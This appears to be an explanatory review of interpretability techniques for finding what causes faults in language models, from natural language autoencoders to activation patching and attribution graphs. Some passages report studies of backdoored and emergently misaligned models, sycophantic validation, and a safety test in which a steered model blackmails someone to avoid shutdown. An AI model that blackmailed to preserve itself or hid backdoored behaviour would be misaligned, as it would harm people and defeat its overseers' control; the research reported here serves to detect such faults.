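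A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a token and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimises the average of:

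‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

A description that omits something important leads to a poor reconstruction, so the verbalizer learns to include more. The researchers measure success by the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activation and 1 if every reconstruction is exact. Untrained copies produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both the verbalizer and the reconstructor on summaries of ordinary text, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the verbalizer for good reconstructions, raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions still miss 20% to 40% of the variance.

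The loss does not require a description to be true or even readable. The starting point and a penalty for drifting from it keep the text readable, but the descriptions still include false statements. For example, given a passage about a dynasty, an NLA may name a king the passage never mentions. The theme is usually right even when such details are wrong, and claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

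In one of their cases, even a loose description led to a cause. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from slight evidence that the user's first language was Russian. The prompt's mention of vodka seemed a likely cause, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to champagne. They searched for training examples that could teach this behavior and found some whose prompts had been translated into English but whose replies had been left in the original language. The candidate here was a hypothesis in words, which led them to the training data rather than to a direction they could edit.

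NLAs are expensive to train, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained ones for several open models. They also report that agents given NLAs did better at auditing a deliberately misaligned model.

### The dispute over single neurons

All of these methods analyze directions that combine many neurons, an approach researchers turned to because single neurons seemed uninterpretable. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, as Cammarata recalls, a rater scored neurons on a scale up to 14, and the median score was 0. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started, from the same year, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

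Cammarata now argues that better tools and newer models lead to a different conclusion. In many current models, a neuron multiplies two sums, so its activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. The two signs, or poles, can have different jobs. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related ones, while 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata also argues that many apparent mixtures developed in small steps during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence.

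The 90% figure depends on judgement, as Cammarata acknowledges. It changes with how many weak activations the rater considers and what the rater counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which a strict rater could count as three things.

A companion paper from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the readability of neurons more objectively. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron in a sample from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only that description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This comparison is easy because random text is seldom related to the description. It doesn't show whether a "Titanic" neuron also responds to the Lusitania, which someone debugging a model needs to know. Tigges and colleagues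 accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic studied neurons by their outputs in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, using the Jacobian lens to read what each neuron adds to the residual stream. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron responds to inputs that look unrelated but always promotes the word "John". It does so when the prompt asks about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic description, of the kind Transluce's search relied on, doesn't mention John.

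The example also shows why a readable neuron may be a bad one to edit. An engineer who switched off the "John" neuron to stop the model recommending the password cracker could also damage its answer about the Gospel. Knowing what the neuron outputs makes this side effect easier to foresee but does not prevent it.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text in the companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They chose the neurons without labelled examples, using the neurons' descriptions, the passages that activated them most and their Jacobian-lens readings. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than trained classifiers. In steering, they did about as well as trained methods. Single neurons are therefore a reasonable choice for an engineer with no labels, but one who has labels should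 train a probe.

The main published objection is to a figure from Tigges and colleagues. They kept only the most active neurons on each token, set the others to zero, and found that dropping 92.2% of the neurons raised the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) point out that this figure comes from a single model. That model is a mixture of experts, which divides each MLP into many blocks and sends every token to only a few. Tigges and colleagues left one block that is always on untouched. inneratom-ai calculate that the rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 8%, when that block is included.

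inneratom-ai then allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models and counted how many neurons each one had to keep per token. Larger models needed a smaller share but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody can read 286,000 neurons to explain one token. But this is the number needed to preserve the model's predictions in general, and a single behaviour may need far fewer. In Arora and colleagues' study of verb agreement, about 200 neurons were enough.

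Neither side's figures settle the question for an unusual fault. Loss is averaged over ordinary text, so removing weak activations, as Tigges and colleagues did, could raise it very little even if a fault that affects one prompt in a thousand depends entirely on them. testingthewaters (2026) raises a similar concern about which prompts researchers test in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. People want interpretability largely for understanding unexpected behaviour in new situations, and success on familiar text is weak evidence that it will work there. inneratom-ai plan a labelling study of the 90% claim, which would address the part of the dispute that their counts leave open.

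### Comparing a model with its earlier self

If a fault appeared after fine-tuning, the engineer can ignore whatever the model did before. The engineer runs the base and fine-tuned models on the same texts, and the candidates are the components that respond differently. This would have been a natural next step in the harm-pressure case, where the base model answered all 129 questions correctly.

Neurons are convenient for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning starts from the old weights, so each neuron usually has a clear counterpart in the new version, whereas two separately trained SAE dictionaries may share only a minority of their latents. Shone and Dunlap compared models neuron by neuron after giving them hidden faults. Some had backdoors, which are bad behaviours that a trigger phrase switches on. Others had emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow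 bad habit makes a model misbehave widely, or had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The comparison identified neurons behind the trained behaviour and helped an auditor discover what that behaviour was. They also found that fine-tuning reuses neurons' existing functions, so an engineer who looks only for new features could miss a responsible neuron that may be an old one now active in new places.

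An engineer can also use the Jacobian lens to make the same comparison in words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the lens readings for the trained assistant included safety concerns and empathy while it was still processing the user's message, and those for the base model did not. This comparison also finds the changes that the developers intended. To narrow the list, the engineer needs to use the contrast pairs again to find components that changed between versions and also respond differently to good and bad prompts.

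### False discoveries

All of these searches examine many features and keep the ones that stand out. If an engineer tests 1,000 features unrelated to the fault and keeps every one whose difference between good and bad runs would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, about 50 will pass. If the same test were run on the roughly 459,000 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and none were related to the fault, about 23,000 would pass.

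If another ten features really do track the fault, and the test detects 80% of such features, the list will have about 58 entries. Only eight of them are real, so 86% are false. Testing all 58 again on held-back pairs, at the same 5% level, would leave two or three false candidates and six or seven real ones. A modest number of held-back pairs can therefore greatly improve the list.

Engineers can also make the first test stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 1,000 features each has to pass at 0.005%. The chance of even one false discovery is then at most 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks m features from the smallest probability to the largest, finds the last one, at rank k, whose probability is no more than 0.05 × k/m, and keeps every feature up to that rank. On average, no more than about 5% of the features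 it keeps are false, as long as the tests don't depend on one another in certain ways. Benjamini–Hochberg is usually the better choice for a shortlist that will go on to further experiments.

A feature can pass a strict threshold only if there are enough pairs of runs. Suppose the engineer simply counts the pairs in which a feature is stronger in the bad run. With 1,000 features, passing the Bonferroni threshold takes at least 16 pairs, and with only 16 the feature must differ in the same direction in all of them. With 459,000 neurons, the minimum is 25 pairs, again all in the same direction.

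Statistical corrections address chance, but a candidate feature can reflect a real pattern that has nothing to do with what the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "active" regions because they had not corrected for the number of tests. The paper describes a similar experiment on BERT, an older language model, with all its weights replaced by random numbers. Although this network had learned nothing, some of its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance. A correction for multiple tests would remove the weak correlations, but the probe's success is harder to dismiss because even a random network preserves some information about which words are in the review.

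A sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent with a clear label and convincing examples may reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model learned. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and used an automatic test to score how well a short description fit each latent. The scores were similar to those for trained transformers.

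*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the whole search again on a randomised copy of the model. If a probe scores 85% on the real model and 75% on the randomised copy, the finding to explain is the ten-point difference, not the 35 points above chance. Other comparisons are narrower. Randomising one layer tests whether that layer matters, and examining a checkpoint saved early in training shows whether the candidate feature was there before the fault.

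Even if a candidate passes these checks, other features may fit the data equally well. The paper calls this non-identifiability and describes it as the more fundamental problem. If "mentions harm" and "sounds hostile" are always present together in the bad prompts, collecting more prompts of the same kind will never show which one causes the fault. The engineer has to write prompts in which only one of the two is present, or change each feature inside the model and see whether the fault goes away.

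## Testing whether a feature caused the output

A feature can have no influence on the answer even if it passes every statistical check, has a readable label and is active on the failing prompt.

### Two features for "green"

In a May 2026 note, Goel and colleagues asked a model for the colour of grass and examined two features, A and B, that were active on the prompt. Both responded to the word "green" in similar coding texts, made green-related words more likely, and were active on the same token in similar middle layers. Suppressing feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing feature A had no effect.

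The two features connect to different later features. To find these connections, the researchers take the weights linking a feature to each later feature and adjust them for how often the two are active together. Feature B connects to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". Feature A connects to features for writing hex codes, the six-digit colour codes used on web pages. This suggested that A should matter when the model is asked for a hex code. Asked for the hex value of green, the model normally answers 00FF00, but with A suppressed it answered 0000FF, which is blue. So A does affect some outputs, but it did not cause the answer about grass.

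Goel and colleagues then collected 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely each was to be that one, and scored the ranking as (rank of the right feature − 1) / (number of features in the group − 1). Ranking the right feature first scores 0, and random guessing averages 0.5.

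| What Opus 4.7 saw about each feature | Normalized rank |
|---|---|
| Texts on which it is most active | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of four, a score of 0.457 means the right feature ranked 2.4 on average, and 0.355 means it ranked 2.1. Guessing would give an average rank of 2.5. The information that engineers usually read was therefore almost useless here, and the connections helped only a little. Ten groups is a small sample, and the researchers chose features that were hard to tell apart, but the candidate features for a real fault are often just as similar.

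The same problem came up in a safety test in which an AI assistant has the chance to blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the test and refuses. The researchers found several features related to desperation, and strengthening one of them made the model blackmail. Strengthening the others did not, although at least one had very similar top examples.

### What counts as a cause

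Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, take their definition of a cause from the philosopher David Lewis: an event depends on a cause if it would happen with the cause and would not happen without it. In a neural network, an engineer can test this directly by running the same prompt twice. With m for some measure of the output, z₁ for the component's normal activation and z₂ for a substitute:

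effect = m(activation = z₁) − m(activation = z₂)

The result of an ablation depends heavily on the value that replaces the original activation. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average over many texts, and resample ablation uses its value on some other prompt. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all three on one scale and shows that they can be very different interventions. The paper studies how models judge statements true or false, using pairs that differ in one detail. A dose of +1 leaves a neuron at its normal activation, 0 puts it midway between its activations on the two statements, and −1 gives it the activation from the opposite statement.

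Suppose one neuron has activation 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. The midpoint is 4 and half the difference is 2, so setting the neuron to zero is a dose of (0 − 4)/2 = −2, twice as far from the midpoint as its activation on the false statement. If a second neuron has activations 3 and −3, the midpoint is zero, so setting it to zero is a dose of 0. Zeroing both neurons removes the signal from the second but more than reverses it in the first, so the first may look more important than it is.

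### Patching in both directions

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend patching over ablation in most situations, because an engineer can choose exactly what changes. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different outputs, with their tokens lined up.
2. Run both, record the outputs, and save the activations from the first.
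3. Run the second prompt again. When the model reaches the chosen component, overwrite its activation with the saved one and let the run continue.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards that of the first prompt.
5. Repeat in the other direction, then for the other pairs and candidates.

Testing takes less compute if it begins with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one layer, and moves to single heads, neurons or features only where the large pieces have an effect.

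Researchers call the run that shows the behaviour "clean" and the other "corrupted". These names are awkward in debugging because the behaviour to explain is a fault, so the failing run is called "clean".

| Direction | Result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Failing run into good run ("denoising") | The fault appears | The activation is sufficient for the fault, given the rest of the good run |
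| Good run into failing run ("noising") | The fault disappears | The activation is necessary for the fault on this prompt |

Neither result implies the other. If a fault needs two components together, copying only one into the good run won't produce it, but replacing either one in the failing run will remove it. If either component is enough to produce the fault, copying one into the good run will produce it, but replacing one in the failing run won't remove it because the other is still there. An engineer who patches in only one direction could therefore miss both components. The attention heads that Sandoval identified as the cause of the decimal error passed in both directions, which is the strongest part of that evidence.

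A sufficient component may also be only the last step of the mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Patching in the neuron's activation restores the answer without patching the head, because the activation already includes the head's effect. For the same reason, patching the entire residual stream just before the output always restores the full output, but does not show where the fault began. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that other pathways may also be sufficient, so a successful patch does not show that a component is *the* mechanism.

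### Scoring the result

Most patches move the output only part of the way, so the engineer needs to measure how far it moved. The usual measure is the logit difference, which is one answer's logit (its score before the model turns scores into probabilities) minus another's.

Take "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as the corrupted one. Suppose the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome" is 4 on the clean run and −2 on the corrupted run, and that copying one component's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run raises it to 2.5. The formula that Zhang and Nanda (2023) use in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* then gives:

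share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 75%

The same patch scores differently on other measures. If we count only the two city tokens, the probability of "Paris" is 98% on the clean run, 12% on the corrupted run and 92% after patching, so the patch restores 93% of the lost probability. It restores all of the accuracy, because "Paris" is again the top answer. A weaker patch that raised the logit difference from −2 to −0.5 would restore 25% of the logit difference, 30% of the probability and none of the accuracy.

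Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most among the metrics for measuring a patch's effect. A component's contribution to the residual stream adds almost directly to the logit difference, whereas the same contribution can change a probability by 1 percentage point or 40, depending on its starting value. But the logit difference also rises if a patch merely lowers the wrong answer's logit, so it helps to look at the two logits separately.

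Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda looked for one such component, an attention head in GPT-2 small. On the corrupted run the right answer already had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. The head scored −0.022, just short of the −0.027 needed to stand out. They did find it when they measured the logit difference instead.

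The choice of corrupted prompt matters at least as much. Causal tracing, the 2022 method behind the ROME fact editor, corrupts the prompt by adding random noise to the vectors that represent its subject. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing the subject with a similar one, such as the Colosseum with the Eiffel Tower. They looked for the MLP layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL and found a clear peak around layer 16 when they used noise, but a barely noticeable one when they swapped subjects. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

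Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states it never encountered in training. In a task where the model has to choose the correct one of two names, certain heads normally give that name 58% of their attention. With noise, the two names got nearly equal attention, 26% and 21%, while a swap left the pattern intact. They recommend swaps wherever possible, though they do not call the results from noise false.

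A swap tests only the property it changes. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre finds components that handle the landmark, while translating the sentence into Italian finds components that handle the language. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" finds components that determine which fact the model recalls. All of these components may help produce the answer, but each swap misses the components that the other two find.

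### Attribution as a shortcut

Each patch or ablation needs its own run of the model, and the dictionaries that OpenAI's researchers use typically have 2 million latents. Attribution estimates all the effects at once. Let L be the log-loss of a completion, which is larger the less probable the model finds the completion. Let r be the reading of the activation along a latent's direction, and r̄ the average reading over many texts. Mean ablation changes r to r̄. If the loss changes at a constant rate between the two values, then:

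L(r̄) − L(r) ≈ slope × (r̄ − r) = −slope × (r − r̄)

One backward pass, a calculation also used in training, gives the slope of the loss with respect to every latent. Suppose a latent's value is 5 on this prompt and 1 on average, and the loss falls by 0.3 for each unit the value rises. The attribution is −(−0.3) × (5 − 1) = 1.2. Ablating the latent by setting it to its average should therefore raise the loss by about 1.2, which makes the completion about 3.3 times less likely.

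If the output is sensitive to a feature, activating that feature could change the completion. But if the feature's activation was average, it did not help cause this completion.

The estimate fails when the slope is not constant. Suppose the output is 1/(1 + e^−a), an S-shaped curve, where a is an activation equal to 6. Ablating a to 0 lowers the output from 0.998 to 0.5, a drop of 0.498. But the curve is almost flat at 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so attribution predicts a drop of only 0.015. The engineer would remove this component from the list even though ablating it roughly halves the output.

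Integrated gradients, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists as the remedy for this kind of failure, replace the slope at the starting point with its average along the way:

effect = (a − a₀) × average slope between a₀ and a

With a₀ = 0 and only three measurements, at 5, 3 and 1, the slopes are 0.0066, 0.0452 and 0.1966. Their average is 0.0828, and multiplying it by 6 gives 0.497, which is almost exactly right.

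Transformers do have flat stretches like this. An attention head that already gives one token nearly all its attention barely responds to a small change. *AtP* (2024) identifies this as one of two main reasons attribution misses important components. The other is that positive and negative effects cancel. In an earlier test on connections between components, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak correlation between attribution and true patching effects (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were too large by about a factor of two. Attribution still found circuits better than slower methods did, because finding a circuit requires a good ranking of the connections rather than exact effect sizes.

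Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the way later layers respond, not to the component itself. They estimate the error from the curvature of the output and divide it by the attribution to get a reliability score. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the attribution. In the S-curve example the score is about 3, so the engineer would know not to trust the 0.015. They compute the attribution for every component, then correct only the attributions with high scores.

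A single curvature correction would raise the 0.015 only to 0.059, so for large changes the paper applies the correction in several steps. On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. The paper estimates that integrated gradients takes about 25 GPU-days per task on models of this size.

Missed components do more harm than false alarms because nobody tests the missed ones again. *AtP* proposes patching random groups of the low-scoring components. If patching these groups has little effect, any cause still hidden among them is probably small.

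### One latent behind two faults

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers used attribution to find the causes of two faults. They began with a model that had become misaligned on other subjects after OpenAI fine-tuned it to give inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of completions, each pair containing one misaligned and one acceptable response to the same prompt. For every latent, they computed the attribution for each completion, averaged it over the prompt's tokens, and subtracted one average from the other.

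The slopes can separate the two completions because they depend on the completion, whereas the activations on the prompt are the same for both.

The researchers kept the 100 latents with the largest differences in attribution and steered with each in turn. They suppressed the latent in the misaligned model to see whether the misalignment decreased, and strengthened it in a separate, well-behaved model to see whether misalignment appeared. GPT-5 graded the results. They did the same with the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the two models. OpenAI had earlier found a "misaligned persona" latent using this kind of comparison.

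More of the latents chosen by attribution could change the behaviour, in both directions, and their average effect was larger. As a control, the researchers steered with random latents. Their plots show the typical range of those effects as a grey band, but they give no figures for it.

The second fault was in a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. With 148 pairs of completions, attribution again did better than activation differences.

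The same latent ranked first by attribution in both cases. Of all the latents the researchers tested, it also produced each fault most strongly, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. It promotes words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and is most active on long political arguments. Steering with it produces inflammatory text, and the researchers named it the "provocative" feature.

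This is good evidence that attribution makes a better shortlist, though the comparison was slightly uneven because only the attribution ranking used completions already sorted into good and bad. The 53% and 40% figures come from strengthening the latent, which shows that it can produce the faults but not that it produced the original bad completions. Suppressing it in the faulty model is a better test of that. An engineer who suppressed it would need to check the effect on legitimate political argument, since that is where the latent is most active.

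### When other components compensate

An ablation may have little effect because the rest of the network makes up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter DeepMind model, using 1,209 prompts about facts. The researchers measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's chosen token. The total effect is how much that score falls when the researchers ablate the layer and later layers respond to the change.

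For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though losing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. After the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the chosen token, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score.

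*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same thing with single attention heads in several model families. In its example, a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right token, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, so the rest of the network makes up the other 0.3. The amount made up varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

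Before its last step, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. On average, this amplification alone made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. Zero ablation distorts the stream's size most, which is one more reason to avoid it.

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does. In four models, they found one or two neurons that carry just over half of the total effect on true-or-false verdicts. They changed the dose of these neurons step by step and measured how 81 later neurons and directions responded. For 68 of them, the contribution to the verdict followed a straight line:

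contribution = constant + slope × dose

The slope was negative for 52 of the 68. Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights because they work against the main neurons even in a normal run. Suppose a neuron adds 1 to the right answer's score and a counterweight that responds to it subtracts 0.7. Ablating the neuron removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.3. The drop is small because the counterweight no longer subtracts 0.7, but it can look as though another component has started compensating for the ablation.

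The straight lines are convincing for this task, and they also predicted the effects of held-out doses. But the researchers chose the 81 candidates for promoting or suppressing words about truth and falsity, so we don't know how common counterweights are in ordinary text.

A weak effect from ablating a component alone doesn't rule it out as a cause. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests a better search on GPT-2 small, where earlier work had identified eight backup heads for the task of choosing between two names. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone gave an AUC of 0.60. AUC is the probability that a backup head ranks above a head that isn't one, and 0.5 is chance. Ablating the three main heads first, then ranking the others by how much their importance had grown, raised the AUC to 0.94. An engineer who has found one cause of a fault should therefore ablate it and run the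 search again.

### Directions that work without being used

Patching can also give a false positive, especially when the patched direction was found by optimization. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a common method, adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the output as intended. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a direction can have this effect even if the model does not normally use it.

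The smallest example is a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units with activations x, 0 and x, and its output is 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third. Only the third unit passes x to the output. The first has no effect because its weight is 0, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

The network's units are (1, 0, 1) on input 1 and (5, 0, 5) on input 5. Suppose we patch from the second run into the first along the direction halfway between the first two units, (0.71, 0.71, 0). The reading along this direction is 0.71 in the first run and 3.54 in the second, a difference of 2.83, so the patch adds 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71, 0) = (2, 2, 0). The units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the second run, although the patch does not change the third unit. The patch takes the difference between the runs from the first unit, which has no effect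 on the output, and uses it to activate the second, which is normally inactive.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". They looked for a direction that represents which name came first, and measured how much a patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, with 100% meaning that the preference is gone. As a check, they removed the part of each direction that doesn't affect the output of the next set of weights.

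| What they copied | Fall in preference for the right name |
|---|---|
| A whole MLP layer | −8% |
| One learned direction in that layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| One learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

Makelov and colleagues concluded that the direction in the MLP layer was an illusion because it lost most of its effect. They concluded that the direction in the residual stream was real, since it kept nearly all of its effect.

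Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They apply the check to the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees is the right answer. The unit keeps only 20% of its effect, giving an output of 1.8 instead of 5. By the same arithmetic, the misleading direction keeps 40%, so the wrong direction scores higher on the check. Rescaling the shortened directions to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do in their code, gives both their full effect, and the check then can't distinguish them. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in so small a network, because a change of coordinates swaps the two directions. They maintain that it is meaningful in a real transformer, whose components are physically separate.

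Wu and colleagues also argue that the GPT-2 experiment failed to find anything, because the learned direction in the MLP layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to the same behavior, so one that moves the preference halfway is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Both groups still found the information in the residual stream and not in the MLP layer.

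The simplest warning is in the first row of the table, where copying the whole layer did nothing useful. A single direction inside that layer should therefore not have had a large effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) turns this into a general test by proving that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole layer scores −8% and one direction scores 46.7%, everything else in the layer must contribute about −55%. Copying only the learned direction leaves out the part that normally cancels its effect.

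Tanyel and Ayvaz found that directions learned with distributed alignment search (DAS) often change the output more than replacing the entire input does. In one small model, a learned direction moved the answer three times as far. They attribute the excess to the training objective, which usually rewards a direction for changing the output as much as possible. When they trained directions to match the real effect instead, most of the excess disappeared.

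An engineer should therefore patch the whole component first. If patching the direction found by the search has a larger effect, the engineer should treat the excess as a product of the search. This test misses the misleading direction in the three-unit network, which changes the output exactly as much as the whole layer does. A difference of means is less prone to this problem because nobody tunes it to change the output.

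## Tracing the path from input to output

A causal test can show that a feature affects an answer without showing what activated the feature or how its effect reached the output. Suppose a model names the wrong capital for the state containing some city. It may have placed the city in the wrong state, or it may have the right state but the wrong capital. If the model has the wrong state, suppressing only the feature that promotes the wrong capital leaves that error in place, and the model could also name the wrong governor. Knowing the path helps the engineer choose which step to change and foresee side effects, because a feature early in the path may feed many other computations. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes a similar case for studying circuits, since feature analysis describes activations in isolation and many behaviours arise from components working together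 across layers.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph maps the steps that led to one output on one prompt. Its nodes include tokens, features and possible outputs, and its edges are the effects of one node on another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the version that later tools have adopted.

The first obstacle is the MLP layers. Their neurons apply a nonlinear function, so the effect of one feature on another through an MLP depends on whatever else is active. A transcoder gets around this. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of rebuilding the activations it reads, it predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input. It can therefore stand in for the MLP, with its latents (which Anthropic calls features) taking the place of the neurons. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes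 to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With xℓ for the residual stream at layer ℓ, aℓ for the features' activations there and ŷℓ for the predicted MLP output:

aℓ = JumpReLU(Eℓxℓ)

ŷℓ = D₁→ℓ a₁ + D₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Dℓ→ℓ aℓ

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training adjusts the matrices E and D to minimise a loss much like a sparse autoencoder's. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

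Swapping the transcoder in for every MLP gives a replacement model, whose errors build up from layer to layer. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore make two corrections. They measure how far the transcoder's prediction is from the real MLP output at each layer and token, and add the difference back as a constant, called an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns, along with the numbers used for rescaling, at their values in the original run. On this prompt, the corrected model gives exactly the original output. Its features now affect one another linearly, so each edge is a simple product:

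edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The weight covers every route from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. In an example with invented numbers, "Texas" has activation 5 and a weight of 0.6 to "say Austin", and "say a capital" has activation 4 and a weight of 0.5. Their edges into "say Austin" are 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 4 × 0.5 = 2. If an error node contributes −1, the total input to "say Austin" is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4.

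Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the last step is pruning. The algorithm ignores the signs of the edges and divides each one by the total flowing into its target. In the example, "Texas" supplies 3/6 of the input to "say Austin", or 50%. If "Dallas" supplies 80% of the input to "Texas", its influence on "say Austin" along this path is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Adding up all paths of every length gives each node's influence on the output. With A for the matrix of shares, and I for the identity matrix:

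influence = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves one node in ten and about one edge in 500. The remaining graph can still have hundreds of nodes, many with nearly the same role, and the researchers group these by hand into "supernodes". They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce this work.

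### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answered "Austin". It could have worked out the state first or used a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, "Dallas" features promoted "Texas" features, and "capital" features promoted a group of features that make the model name some capital. Both paths led to "say Austin" features. Another path ran from "Dallas" to "say Austin" without passing through "Texas", so the model appeared to combine two-step reasoning with a direct association.

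The researchers then tested the graph on the original model by inhibiting each group of features, which they had chosen beforehand. To inhibit a group, they set its features to a negative multiple of their normal activations. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

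In the most convincing test, researchers first ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to identify the features that represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this result. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, though some required stronger activations.

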